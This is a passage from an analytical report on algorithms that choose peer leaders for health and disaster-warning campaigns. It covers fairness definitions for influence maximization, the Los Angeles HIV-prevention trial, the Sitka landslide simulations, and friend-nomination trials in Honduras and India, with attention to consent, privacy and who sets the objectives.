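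Staff had more influence over the planner than young people did. Yadav designed HEALER so that shelter officials could replace people it recommended, and it would then revise the rest of its plan. Officials' reluctance to use the algorithms hindered wider adoption, so he also proposed software that would explain the recommendations to convince them that the choices were good. An explanation could also help someone challenge a choice, but only if a person with authority would respond to the challenge, and the proposal did not include such a person.

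Young people had the power to refuse to take part, decline an invitation or stop coming, and the objections to sharing Facebook data show that some used it. The trial collected data on friendships through interviews instead, although the inaccuracy of Facebook ties would have been reason enough for that change. But refusing is different from contesting the planner's goal, because a person who stays away does not oblige anyone to reconsider it and also drops out of the population the planner is trying to reach.

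In the trial, staff told participants that the algorithm would use the names they gave to select peer leaders, which was more open than collecting the names without saying why. The explanation might have made participants more willing to name their friends, or led them to leave out someone who would not want the attention. The preprint does not compare what participants disclosed with and without the explanation, so its effect is unknown.

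Participants could list up to ten friends at the centre, who might not have agreed to take part in the study. Two research assistants then checked whether each friend had enrolled, and the team discarded the names of those who had not. This kept them out of the planner's map, but the researchers had still learned who some of those people's friends were. The Facebook application in the first pilot was stricter in this one respect, because it collected no information about anyone outside the study.

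CHANGE needs interviews with only a fifth of the young people because those interviewees describe their ties to others. This is its main practical advantage, but it makes consent harder to obtain. In the pilot and the trial, researchers asked all participants about their friends, so the method saved them no time. In ordinary use it would save a good deal of time, but much of the map would consist of people who appear in it only because a friend named them. Some of them would first hear of the programme when staff came to interview them or invite them to a training session. That might be harmless or even welcome for most, but a record of who their friends are could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner.

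The surveys asked the young people about sex, testing, knowledge and friends, but the two published reports do not quote them on how it felt to be chosen, passed over or named. Participation gives partial evidence of how those chosen felt. In the first pilot, only one of the people staff contacted declined to become a leader, and in the trial 91% of leaders checked in at least once. The trial's surveys ended after three months, too early to show whether the change in behaviour lasted or prevented any infections. Rice and colleagues intended to put CHANGE online, free for any community agency to use. An agency that adopted the software outside a study would also be adopting its objective, and would have to make its own rules about whose names it could collect.

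## Who is left out when the planner maximizes total reach

A planner that maximizes total reach chooses as seeds the people who add most to the count, and they are seldom in small or thinly connected groups. The seven-person example showed this with one pair of friends. In *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019) looked for the same pattern among homeless young people. Three of these researchers, Bryan Wilder, Eric Rice and Milind Tambe, had also worked on the Los Angeles trial, whose planner counted everyone equally. The team took friendship networks from HIV-prevention work, along with each person's birth sex, gender identity, race and sexual orientation, and simulated what share of each group different plans would reach.

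### Two definitions of a fair share

As before, σ(S) is the expected number of people reached from a seed set S. Let σᵢ(S) be the expected number reached in group i, which has nᵢ members. Maximin fairness tells the planner to raise the coverage of the worst-covered group as far as possible:

max over S of [ min over i of σᵢ(S) / nᵢ ]

If several plans tie, the planner chooses the one with the largest total reach. Tsang and colleagues connect this rule to disparate impact, a legal concept under which a policy is suspect if one group succeeds under it much less often than others. The drawback is that when a group has few friendships, the planner keeps giving it seeds for very little gain, which leaves every other group worse off.

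Diversity constraints ask instead that no group could do better by taking its share of the seeds and running its own programme. If there are k seeds for n people, group i's share is kᵢ = k × nᵢ / n, rounded up. Let Bᵢ be the largest number of its own members that the group could expect to reach with kᵢ seeds if information travelled only along friendships inside the group. The planner solves

max σ(S) subject to σᵢ(S) ≥ Bᵢ for every group i

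With 15 seeds for 65 people, a group of 13 is entitled to whatever three seeds could achieve inside it. That could be most of the group if the 13 are close friends, but it is only three people if none of them know each other. The rule avoids placing many seeds in groups where they do little, but it also guarantees less to people who are isolated from one another, and isolation may be the reason they need help.

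Neither definition has the diminishing returns that make greedy selection reliable. Suppose there are two groups of two people, none of them friends, and the planner has already chosen one person in each group. Choosing a third person leaves the worse-covered group at 50%, so the maximin score doesn't change. Choosing the fourth raises it to 100%. A greedy planner evaluates only the next seed, so it finds no benefit in the third choice. Tsang and colleagues therefore set a coverage target for every group, search for seeds that meet all the targets, and raise the targets until the search fails. The search repeatedly adjusts the seeds while adding weight to the groups that lag furthest behind.

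### What plain maximization missed

The main simulations used four networks of 60 to 70 homeless young people, with 15 seeds and a sharing probability of 0.1. Each attribute divided a network into two to six groups. Tsang and colleagues ran plain greedy maximization and the two fair planners 30 times on each network.

Plain maximization did worst on both definitions of fairness. When people were grouped by sexual orientation, it almost never reached one minority, which got one seed in one run and none in the others. At a sharing probability of 0.1, a seed with three friends informs only 0.3 friends on average, so most of the people reached are the seeds themselves, and almost no one in a group without a seed is reached.

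Diversity constraints reduced groups' average shortfall from the share they were owed by about 55–65%. They also improved coverage of the worst-covered group, although they aren't designed to do so directly. The maximin planner generally did best for the worst-covered group but met the diversity constraints surprisingly poorly, probably because it concentrated on poorly connected people and left other groups short of their share.

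To measure how much fairness reduces total reach, Tsang and colleagues divide the largest total reach they can find by the fair plan's total reach, and call the ratio the "price of fairness". On these networks it was between 1.05 and 1.15, so if plain maximization reached 20 people, a fair plan would reach one to three fewer. Using this term means taking total reach as the standard and any departure from it as a loss, which is itself a judgement about the objective. Someone who cared most about the neglected minority could equally well speak of the "price of maximizing reach".

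The researchers repeated the exercise on 20 artificial networks of 500 people, built to resemble communities in California's Antelope Valley, where people tend to befriend others of similar age, ethnicity and neighbourhood. Plain maximization treated men and women about equally because they mixed freely. But when people were grouped by both region and ethnicity, it never reached one of the groups in any run. Plain maximization reached more than 1.4 times as many people in total as maximin fairness across regions did.

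These results, like the others on fair planners below, come from simulations on networks that researchers collected, estimated or generated. Nobody trained peer leaders chosen by a fairness rule and measured the results. Gaps in the surveys also carry over into the simulations. If members of one group are less willing to name their friends, the group looks harder to reach than it is, and both fair planners base their choices on that error.

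### How high the price can go

In theory, the price of fairness has no upper limit. Tsang and colleagues prove this for maximin fairness, using a network shaped like the seven-person example. It has a hub with s friends, and a pair connected only to each other. The planner chooses one seed. One member of the pair forms a group alone, and everyone else belongs to the second group.

Training the hub reaches 1 + ps people on average, where p is the sharing probability, but the person in the group of one gets nothing, so the maximin score is zero. Training that person's friend gives both groups something. The maximin planner must therefore choose within the pair, where total reach is only 1 + p. The price is

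(1 + ps) / (1 + p)

With four friends and p = 0.5, this is 3 / 1.5 = 2. With 100 friends it is 34, and it keeps growing with the size of the star.

The paper makes the same claim for diversity constraints, but the printed proof assumes that p is below 1/s and then lets s grow without limit while p stays fixed, which is contradictory. A different network shows that the claim is still right. Suppose there are ten seeds, and a tenth of the population forms ten large stars of equal size, while the other nine tenths have no friends. Plain maximization puts one seed at the centre of each star. Diversity constraints reserve nine seeds for the friendless people, who can't tell anyone else, and leave one for the stars, so total reach falls almost tenfold.

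Both networks are extreme. The homeless young people surveyed had a handful of friends each, often in other groups, which is probably why fairness rules reduced total reach so little in their networks. Before rejecting a fairness rule because it would reduce total reach, an agency should measure the loss on its own network.

### One number for aversion to inequality

Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, objected that the existing rules commit a programme to one idea of fairness and can waste resources by enforcing it strictly. They built the concern for fairness into the score instead. If u_c is the share of group c that a plan reaches and n_c is the group's size, the plan's welfare is

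W = Σ n_c × u_c^α / α for α below 1 and not equal to 0

W = Σ n_c × log(u_c) for α = 0

Economists call this an isoelastic function. The parameter α sets the aversion to inequality, with lower values meaning greater aversion. As α approaches 1, the score approaches total reach. As α falls towards minus infinity, the planner improves coverage for the worst-covered group first, then the next worst, and so on. The score has diminishing returns, so the planner can use greedy selection again.

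A small example shows how much α matters. One group has 80 people and the other has 20. Plan A reaches 50% of the large group and 10% of the small one, which is 40 + 2 = 42 people. Plan B reaches 42% of the large group and 30% of the small one, which is 33.6 + 6 = 39.6 people. At α = 0.5, Plan A scores (80 × √0.5 + 20 × √0.1) / 0.5, or 125.79. The table gives the other scores, which are comparable only within a row.

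| Objective | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reach | 42 | 39.6 | A |
| Welfare, α = 0.5 | 125.79 | 125.60 | A, narrowly |
| Welfare, α = 0.4 | 171.48 | 172.25 | B |
| Welfare, α = 0 | −101.5 | −93.5 | B |
| Maximin (coverage of worst-covered group) | 10% | 30% | B |

The planner's choice changes at an α of about 0.48. Few people could say whether their aversion to inequality is 0.4 or 0.5, but the expected number of people reached in the small group is two at 0.4 and six at 0.5.

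α is easier to judge when it is converted to weights. Starting from Plan A, reaching one more person in the small group adds (0.5 / 0.1)^(1 − α) times as much welfare as reaching one more in the large group. That is about 2.2 times as much at α = 0.5, 5 times at α = 0, and 15,625 times at α = −5, which Rahmattalabi and colleagues use in their experiments. When α is zero or negative, a plan that reaches no one in some group scores minus infinity, however many other people it reaches.

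### Six principles that conflict

Rahmattalabi and colleagues defend this family of scores with six principles, most of them from welfare economics:

1. A plan scores higher if some group gains and none loses.
2. The names of the groups make no difference.
3. Groups with the same coverage under two plans don't affect the comparison between them.
4. The ranking of plans survives a change in the units of coverage.
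5. Moving a seed raises the score if worse-off groups gain at least as much as better-off groups lose.
6. If moving a seed narrows the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups without lowering total reach, the score rises.

They report that the isoelastic scores satisfy the first five principles, while maximin fairness and diversity constraints each break at least three of the six. But the fourth principle, as they write it, also requires the ranking to stay the same when every group's coverage rises by the same amount, and the isoelastic scores don't meet that requirement. In the example above, with α = 0.4, adding ten percentage points to both groups' coverage under both plans would switch the choice from B back to A.

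Their main theoretical result is that no welfare function satisfies all six principles on every network. The proof uses three groups of 100 people, four seeds, and information that always passes between friends. The first plan reaches 80, 70 and 30 members of the three groups. The second moves one seed from a cluster of ten people in the middle group to a cluster of six people from the best-covered group and four from the worst-covered, so it reaches 86, 60 and 34. Both plans reach 180 people, but the second widens the gap between the best- and worst-covered groups from 50 to 52, so the first is better under the sixth principle. But the second has a higher isoelastic score for every α below 1, because the worst-covered group has gained.

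The conflict comes from friendships between groups, which let a seed meant for one group help another. If there are no ties between groups, the principles are compatible, and Rahmattalabi and colleagues found no conflict on the networks they simulated. But the example has no obviously right answer, because people who care most about the worst-off group would choose the new plan, and people who care about the gap between groups would keep the old one.

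### Sitka, a town estimated from 14 interviews

The largest application of the welfare approach was to Sitka, an Alaskan town of more than 8,000 people where landslides are frequent and one killed three residents in 2015. The idea was to train a limited number of people to pass on advice about how to prepare. Nobody had mapped who knew whom, so Rahmattalabi and colleagues used a stochastic block model, a random network in which the chance of a tie between two people depends only on the groups they belong to.

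The groups and the chances came from 14 interviews that team members held in Sitka between 2018 and 2020. They first interviewed people known locally as leaders or as popular, then followed referrals to a broader range of residents. The interviewer asked each person to sort the community into groups and to say which were cliques and which were isolated. The groups people described overlapped a good deal. For example, two people in different occupations might share a party and a pub. But the model could only use groups that didn't overlap, and the paper says the researchers "coerced" the answers into such groups.

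The 16 resulting groups covered 5,940 people and were defined by traits such as age, politics and time spent in Sitka. The smallest had 112 members (settled Democrats aged 65 or over), and the largest had 693 (Republicans aged 30 to 65 in the transient fishing community). The researchers took some of the group sizes from voter records and an economic survey, and filled the gaps with proxies and assumptions. They also assumed the tie probabilities, which ranged from 0 to 0.10 and were higher for groups that an interviewee had described as close. Several of the original interviewees then checked whether the numbers looked sensible.

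On networks generated this way, with enough seeds for 2–10% of the population, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups ranged from 4 to 26 percentage points, depending on α. Total reach fell by 36% at the smallest gap and by 5% at the largest. Maximin fairness reduced total reach by more than 40% in some cases. A 40% loss equals a price of 1.67 on Tsang and colleagues' scale, far above the 1.05 to 1.15 they found among homeless young people. Fairness reduced reach less when there were more seeds.

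The same paper also tried the approach on six networks of 124 to 296 homeless young people, as if for a suicide-prevention programme, with groups defined by race. With 30 seeds, plain maximization left an average gap of 15.7 points. Setting α to −5 cut this to 2.4 points and lost 3.9% of total reach, while maximin fairness cut it to 2.0 points and lost 10.8%. Some of the difference may come from the software, since the researchers used greedy selection for their own score and Tsang and colleagues' more complicated search for maximin. A better search might reduce the reach lost under maximin.

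*A Community-Partnered Approach to Social Network Data Collection* (Izenberg, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes the real survey of Sitka that followed. Residents were suspicious at first when they learned that they would have to name their contacts and that the researchers would hold identifiable data. Many came to accept the survey after hearing about its possible benefits and the data protection. The survey had 300 participants and produced a network of 802 people. The groups in the network "did not coalesce in the way we expected", and the researchers stopped using their original categories to draw conclusions from the data.

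That undermines the earlier figures of 36% and 5%, which come from simulations of a town made up of 16 groups that the survey didn't find. Izenberg and colleagues saw something closer to a technocratic core surrounded by scattered groups and individuals who may rely on other sources of knowledge. The simulations are still useful for showing that fairness can greatly reduce total reach when groups differ greatly in how well connected they are, but they don't show how much reach a fair plan would lose in Sitka.

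The survey also found problems that no choice of α would fix. According to RAND's *An Early Warning System for Landslides Protects Sitka, Alaska*, the researchers identified a few dozen "super connectors" who seemed to know everyone, and groups who would be very hard to reach in an emergency, such as fishing crews and hunters who spend days in the backwoods. A friend on shore can't pass a warning to a crew with no signal. A fairness rule that counted the crew as poorly covered might keep assigning seeds to it, when the town needed a different channel. Izenberg and colleagues took their findings back to residents in town halls and radio interviews in autumn 2021 and discussed phone chains, trusted news outlets and recruiting "ambassadors" from the network.

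### Fair access to seeds and fair outcomes

Much of the recent work takes the groups and the fairness rule as given and looks for faster ways to compute a plan. *An Asymptotically Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Multiobjective Submodular Maximization at Scale* (2025) gives a near-optimal method for serving many groups' objectives at once. The method in *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (Rui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the best seeds for each group separately and then merges the lists. Its general guarantee is a fraction of the best possible maximin score, equal to about 63% divided by the number of groups. With 16 groups, as in Sitka, that is about 4%, though the method did considerably better than its guarantee on seven real networks.

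Becker, D'Angelo and Ghobadi (2023), in *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization*, point out that under maximin fairness, covering 50% of one group and 100% of the other is better than covering 49.9% of both. They think many people would call the second outcome fairer, and they study planners that must give every group the same coverage. The usual objection to this requirement is that it makes one group much worse off without helping anyone. Exact equality is also often impossible with a single set of seeds, so they let the planner choose the seed set by lottery and equalize each group's expected coverage.

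A plan can give two groups the same expected coverage and still leave out one group or the other every time it is run. *Fairness in Social Influence Maximization via Optimal Transport* (Chowdhary, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a plan that uses a coin toss to decide which of two groups is reached in full and which is not reached at all. Expected coverage is 50% for both, so the plan counts as fair by most measures. The same thing can happen without a coin toss, because information spreads randomly. The paper proposes a measure based on how the groups' outcomes vary together, and planning with it made simulated results fairer with little loss of total reach and sometimes a gain. This matters most for a programme that runs once, such as one at a drop-in centre whose clients change every few months, because there is no later round in which the luck could even out.

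Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, distinguish between equal access to being seeds and equal benefits across groups, which most earlier studies conflated. They use an example with six people to show that the two can be incompatible. Group A is three mutual friends. Group B is a pair of friends and one person with no ties. Each seed adds one unit of benefit to itself and one to each friend, so a seed in group A produces three units and a seed in group B produces at most two. Since the groups are the same size, giving them equal numbers of seeds always leaves B with less benefit. Giving A one seed and B two, including the isolated person, equalizes the benefits but gives B twice the access.

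The same arithmetic works in large networks. In one of the paper's settings, two groups have 500 members each, and people in the better-connected group have about 20 more friends on average. If 10% of each group are chosen as seeds without regard to the network, members of the better-connected group have about two more seeds among their friends. Each seeded friend is worth 0.3 units in the model, so that group ends up about 0.6 units ahead per person. To remove the expected gap, the planner would have to choose roughly 5% of the better-connected group and 15% of the other as seeds.

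Choosing individual seeds carefully can do better. On data from Pokec, a Slovak social network with about 1.6 million users in the analysis, Du and colleagues seeded men and women at equal rates and picked seeds whose friends balanced the benefits. The gap in modelled outcomes almost vanished, and the plan kept 99% of the total benefit. On the networks where one group averaged about 20 more friends per person, no choice of seeds at equal rates could close the gap. On another kind of artificial network with two unequal groups, careful selection at equal rates almost closed the gap but kept only about 66% of the total benefit. The conflict also depends on how information travels. In their tests with the independent cascade, limits on unequal access mattered on three of the four networks when the sharing probability was 0.05, but on none when it was 0.01.

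Du and colleagues call equal access "procedural" fairness, but it concerns only the share of seeds each group receives and gives nobody a say in the procedure. Whether equal access is worth having depends on what being a seed involves. They model being a seed as a benefit. In Los Angeles, the role brought training, pay and most of the gains in HIV knowledge, so a minority without a single leader would have missed those benefits as well as its share of messages. But the role also carried burdens, and a group could reasonably want fewer of its members to bear them. A formula for seed rates cannot determine whether the benefits or the burdens matter more to that group.

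### Who sets alpha and who draws the groups

Rahmattalabi and colleagues leave the choice of α to the "decision-maker", whoever runs the planner. They suggest trying a moderate number of values and keeping the one whose results the user likes best, typically by deciding how large a gap between groups is tolerable. Becker and colleagues also describe the permitted degree of unfairness as the user's choice. In both papers the user is the agency or researcher with the software, who therefore still chooses the objective.

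Their approach does make the choice easier to dispute. Residents can't be expected to have views on α, but they can compare a plan that reaches 42 people, two of them from the small group, with one that reaches about 40, six of them from the small group. An agency could publish these options and ask residents which they prefer. A food charity discussed later in this report put such trade-offs to its stakeholders. Residents of Sitka had already said that they wanted warnings to spread equitably as well as quickly and reliably, which is a reason to reject plain maximization. But neither paper on the town describes residents choosing how much reach to give up for equity.

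The choice of groups matters as much as α but gets less attention. In the suicide-prevention simulations, Rahmattalabi and colleagues merged every racial group with less than 10% of a network into "Other", so the smallest minorities, whom plain maximization is most likely to miss, had no coverage figure of their own. The same problem could arise with sexual orientation. Lesbian, gay, bisexual and questioning young people made up nearly half of the CHANGE arm in Los Angeles, and a planner that treated them as one category could cover them well on average while missing everyone who was questioning.

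Rounding can determine whether a small group is guaranteed anything. With 15 seeds for 65 people, a group of four has a proportional share of 0.92 seeds. Tsang and colleagues round this up to one. Rahmattalabi and colleagues, in their version of diversity constraints, round it down to zero, which guarantees the group nothing.

Some planners use an algorithm to divide people into groups. *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (Abhelakh, Mao and Wang, 2026) studies networks in which people meet in groups, such as school pupils standing near each other, and uses software to detect communities whose members interact mostly with each other. This method needs no sensitive data, but it would not identify a minority whose members are spread thinly across all the communities. The planner could balance its reach perfectly across the communities without reaching anyone in that minority.

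All of these methods also average within groups. Rahmattalabi and colleagues chose group averages because fairness between individuals is hard to achieve when some people have almost no ties. A young person with no friends at the centre therefore counts as well covered if others of the same race are.

*Causal Influence Maximization with Steady-State Guarantees* (2026), a technical paper on a related planner, warns that maximizing total welfare can hide harm to subgroups, and it calls for domain experts to review the objective and for audits of how each subgroup fares. Such an audit requires data on who belongs to which subgroup. A version of CHANGE that protected sexual minorities would need each person's orientation as well as their friendships. Du and colleagues dropped Pokec users whose gender was not on record. If a drop-in centre likewise dropped young people whose orientation was not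 on record, they would have to choose between keeping it private and being counted.

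## Village health campaigns that start from people named by their neighbours

Fairness rules and planners such as CHANGE require data on who is friends with whom, which takes many interviews to collect. Some health campaigns choose their seeds with fewer interviews, by asking a few residents to name someone and then starting with the person named. The objective is still a total, since the aim in tests of the method was for as many villagers as possible to take vitamins, treat their water or follow medical advice on newborns. Residents help choose who hears the advice first, but someone else chooses its content.

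### How friend nomination works

Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tested the method in rural Honduras. They asked every participating adult to name their spouse, best friends and the siblings they were friends with. In villages assigned to friend nomination, they drew 5% of these adults at random, picked one friend at random from each person's list, and made that friend a seed. An agency using the method outside a study could skip the village-wide survey and interview only the 5%.

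The method relies on the same pattern as CHANGE's interviews: people with many friends appear on more lists. Researchers call the result the friendship paradox, because people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. In the seven-person example, the hub has four ties and everyone else has one, so a random person has 10/7, or about 1.4, ties on average. Now suppose the campaign picks a person at random and then one of that person's friends. With probability 4/7 the first person is one of the hub's friends, who can name only the hub. Otherwise the first person is the hub or a member of the pair, and the friend has one tie. The expected number of ties is

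(4/7) × 4 + (3/7) × 1 = 19/7, or about 2.7

If each attempt to share succeeds with probability 0.5, expected reach rises from 2.1 people with a random seed to 2.5 with a nominated one. The pair also has the same 2/7 chance of supplying the seed as in a random draw, whereas a planner that maximizes reach with one seed always picks the hub. But an eighth resident whom nobody named could never be the seed.

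### Four studies

Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist at Yale, is an author of three of the four main studies. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a much larger trial that followed the first Honduran one. *Algorithms for seeding social networks* (Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues, 2022) describes work in residential buildings in Mumbai.

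The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Arun Chandrasekhar, Esther Duflo and Matthew Jackson ran the fourth study, a pair of trials in Indian villages. They asked residents a more pointed question: whom should an outsider speak to so that news reaches the whole village? They used the term "gossips" for the people whom residents named. J-PAL, a research network that tests anti-poverty programmes, summarises the trials in *Using Social Networks to Spread Word-of-Mouth Information Campaigns in Rural India*.

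| Study | Places | Ways of choosing seeds | What the seeds were to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 32 Honduran villages, 5,773 people | 5% of adults: random, most often named, or friends of random people | Multivitamins, and chlorine for drinking water |
| Airoldi and Christakis | 176 Honduran villages, 24,702 people | Eight shares of households from 0 to 100%: random, or friends of random people | Advice on pregnancy, newborns and child health |
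| Alexander and colleagues | 50 buildings in Mumbai, 2,491 women | 20% of women at random, friends of random women, pairs of friends, or no seeds | Iron-fortified salt |
| J-PAL | 213 villages in Karnataka and 521 in Haryana | Random people, or people named as good at spreading news | News of a lottery, and vaccination |

In the first Honduran trial, each seed received one of the products with instructions, plus four tickets for people in other households. Those people could exchange a ticket for the same product at a local shop and then received four more tickets to pass on. For each product, nine villages used each way of choosing seeds. Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the vitamin tickets under friend nomination and 66.2% under random selection, a relative increase of 12.2% (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 17.9). The method made no difference for chlorine, with 54.5% of tickets redeemed under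 friend nomination and 55.6% under random selection.

Starting with the people villagers named most often worked no better than random selection for chlorine and worse for vitamins, where 61.0% of tickets were redeemed. Kim and colleagues suggest that these people tend to be friends with each other, so their tickets circulate in one part of the village. Hsiao and Christakis (2026) later reached a similar conclusion from three studies, that favouring people with more ties may fail when those people are clustered together. The same problem may have slowed the popular peer leaders in Los Angeles.

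The confidence interval for vitamins is probably too narrow. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2018), in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, object that it was calculated as if people in the same village were independent, although the trial was testing whether they influence each other. The effective sample size could be as small as 32, the number of villages. Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between villages. In that model, villagers still redeemed the seeds' own tickets at a higher rate under nomination than under random selection, by a ratio of 1.65 (interval 1.10 to 2.47). For the second round of tickets the ratio was 1.15, which was compatible with no effect, so the evidence for wider spread beyond the seeds' own contacts was weak.

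### The larger Honduran trial

In the second trial, health workers visited the chosen households every month for 22 months. Researchers then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among all participants, including those in households that had no visits. Twenty-two villages had no visits, and in another 22 the health workers were to visit every household. Each of the other combinations of coverage and selection method had 11 villages.

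Airoldi and Christakis asked what share of households a campaign must visit to get results statistically indistinguishable from those of visiting every household. Friend nomination needed a smaller share than random selection on 34 of the 117 measures, with an average reduction of 7.4 percentage points (interval 5.1 to 9.7). When they counted only households that had received at least 15 visits, nomination needed a smaller share on 93 measures, but the average reduction was only 2.9 points (2.2 to 3.6). This second result is also less reliable, because households that accept 15 visits may differ from those that don't.

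For 84 of the 117 measures, the researchers found no clear effect even on the households visited, so matching the fully visited villages on those measures may have been easy. The other 33 are a better test. Nomination did better on 12 of them, with an average saving of 12.3 percentage points of households (6.7 to 18.0). When the analysis used actual visits, it did better on 27, with an average saving of 5.0 points (2.8 to 7.3). In a village of 100 households, sparing five of them 22 visits of up to two hours each would save as much as 220 hours of a health worker's time. Among people whose own households were not visited, nomination achieved the same uptake with a smaller average saving of 1.5 points (0.9 to 2.0), though Airoldi and Christakis found larger benefits when health workers visited few households.

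### Whether naming beats a random draw

*Algorithms for seeding social networks* reports that network-based targeting in Mumbai substantially increased adoption, partly among women the campaign had not targeted. The design included pairs of friends because some practices may spread only when people hear about them from more than one person. The gossip trials also favoured nomination, and the report on the Los Angeles trial by Wilder and colleagues describes that improvement as statistically significant. But Chin and colleagues point out that all the key comparisons with random seeds had p-values above 0.02 and that the confidence intervals spanned orders of magnitude. The gossip trials are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

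Chin, Eckles and Ugander also found a way to test friend nomination with data from experiments that didn't use it. Random selection sometimes picks the same seeds that nomination would have picked, and a researcher who knows the network can calculate how likely each set of seeds was under either method. In the seven-person example, the hub is the seed with probability 1/7 under random selection and 4/7 under nomination. The estimate for nomination therefore gives a weight of 4 to a village where random selection picked the hub, and a weight of 1/4 to a village where it picked one of the hub's friends.

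They applied this method to two experiments in which the seeds were chosen at random. In 150 Chinese villages, where the seeds had attended an intensive session about crop insurance, choosing seeds by nomination instead would have lowered insurance purchases by an estimated 4.4 percentage points (interval from a fall of 9.1 to a rise of 0.9). In 28 American schools with an anti-bullying programme, it would have increased recorded conflicts by an estimated 0.10 per student (interval 0.01 to 0.15). Neither result is firm, because a test better suited to small samples gave p-values of about 0.10 and 0.08. After reweighting, the Chinese data carried only as much information as about 28 villages would.

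Chin and colleagues conclude that nomination would have left the results unchanged or made them slightly worse. They suggest this could be because the survey recorded friendships that don't influence the decision, or because well-connected people are harder to persuade. The two experiments show that the friendship paradox alone doesn't guarantee more uptake. They don't refute the results of the larger Honduran trial, because neither was about village health and both came before those results.

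There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. According to Wilder and colleagues, Mohammad Akbarpour, Suraj Malladi and Amin Saberi showed in 2018 that in some network models an agency may do better to recruit slightly more seeds at random than to map the network carefully. Suppose 70% of a village belongs to one large cluster in which news from any member eventually reaches all the others. With a perfect map, the agency can be sure of placing a single seed in the cluster. If it instead picks three seeds at random, the chance that all of them miss the cluster is 0.3³, or under 3%, so they are nearly as reliable as one seed chosen with the map. The argument is weaker when news stops spreading after a step or two, or when each seed is expensive.

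Friend nomination avoids most of the cost of mapping, so the argument applies to it less strongly. In the Honduran results, a campaign that chose households at random could still have matched nomination on the 33 measures that the visits affected by visiting roughly 5 to 12 more households in every 100. That is substantial extra work when each household takes 22 visits, but very little for a leaflet or a single text message. An agency with an expensive programme and an easily shared message has a reasonable case for asking for names. The trials give little reason to expect a gain from nomination for a practice as demanding as water treatment.

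### Who chose what to promote

Kim and colleagues assessed local needs with community leaders after mapping the networks. According to the article, the leaders identified diarrhoea and poor nutrition as common problems, and the researchers therefore selected chlorine and vitamins. According to the appendix, however, the leaders identified the two products themselves as useful. The team also chose these products, according to the appendix, because it expected them to spread differently and wanted to compare them. Villagers already had cheap chlorine, but they used it mainly to wash clothes.

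*Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* (Shakya, Stafford and colleagues, 2017) sets out the plan for the larger trial. The Inter-American Development Bank was responsible for the health programme, which it designed with two charities, World Vision and Child Fund Honduras. The programme had to fit the needs of the population and the priorities of the Honduran health ministry and the Gates Foundation, the trial's main funder. It also had to suit the experiment. The messages had to be new to villagers so that researchers could detect a change, and the programme could not use radio spots, posters or flyers because they would have made the effect of the networks harder to detect. Health workers would counsel whichever households the draw selected, even a household of two grandfathers. A village that wanted advice on newborn care to reach every mother might have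 preferred a programme that used radio.

Local people did have some influence. The team held interviews and focus groups and ran pilot surveys before the trial. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* (Oles, Alexander and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated the health programme itself in 99 of the villages, describes community leaders as partners and reports extensive local involvement in setting the agenda. Airoldi and Christakis also write that local involvement influenced the choice of objectives. But these accounts include no example of a practice that residents added to the list or removed from it. The details they give concern feasibility, feedback and whether the survey suited the region's culture and language. This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it ran partly through leaders, whose priorities may differ from those of a young mother.

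In its early research, the team also found practices to discourage. Some families wrapped a cloth band, called a fajero, around a newborn's umbilical cord site, and some used cloths dampened with saliva, honey or plant waters during feeding. The team considered both potentially dangerous, and health workers raised them during visits. Parents assigned to the visits were 19.6% more likely not to use the band in the first week (interval 4.2 to 35.1). They were also more likely to have the baby checked within three days and to report breastfeeding immediately after birth. Oles and colleagues found no significant effect on various other practices.

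Newborns can't take part in a focus group, and a doctor may know more than a village leader about infection, so experts have a strong claim to set this part of the agenda. Their claim is weaker for other items on the list, which included contraception, the age at which women should first become pregnant, and fathers' role in childcare. Medical evidence is relevant to these questions too, but people who accept it can still disagree about how to live.

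### A say in the means and a say in the ends

Residents have a say in the means when their judgement affects how a campaign pursues its goal, such as whom it visits first. In the planner's formula, this changes the map of ties or the list of candidates. They have a say in the ends when their judgement affects the goal, including which practices count as success, and this changes the utility function.

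Friend nomination, as used in the first Honduran trial, did not give residents a full say even in the means. They named their friends without knowing how the researchers would choose seeds, and the seeds did not know that a friend had named them. Kim and colleagues withheld this information so that it would not affect the results. That was sound experimental practice, but it meant that residents could not deliberately name a friend they thought suited to the job. The gossip question does let residents make that judgement, but someone else still chooses the message. By contrast, the Indonesian villagers discussed later, who ranked their neighbours' poverty, had some influence over what counted as need.

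None of the four studies compared places that chose their own practices with places that were given a list chosen by others, so they can't show whether giving people a say in the goals would have improved uptake. The chlorine result shows that consultation doesn't guarantee uptake, since community leaders had endorsed the product or at least the need for it.

Choosing how to measure success is also part of choosing the ends, and uptake is only a proxy for health. The salt in the Mumbai trial shows the risk of relying on it. Banerjee, Barnhardt and Duflo (2016), in *Can Iron-Fortified Salt Control Anemia?*, tested salt fortified with iron and iodine in 400 villages in Bihar, half of which could buy it at half price. They attribute their disappointing results partly to low take-up, but also to the salt's low impact on most people even when they ate it more regularly. A better way to choose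 seeds could raise take-up without making the salt more effective. Commercial interests can also favour uptake as a measure. According to the affiliations that Alexander and colleagues list, one of the Mumbai study's four authors worked at Tata Consumer, which sells salt.

### Refusal, harm and unequal uptake

People could refuse to take part, and many did. In the first Honduran trial, 886 of 6,659 eligible people declined. In the second, 18.8% of the people in the researchers' census did not participate, and 65% of these non-participants were men, although one of the programme's goals was to involve fathers. Families who accepted visits could also negotiate which practices to change. In the counselling method that Shakya and colleagues describe, health workers discuss obstacles with the family and list the new practices it agrees to try.

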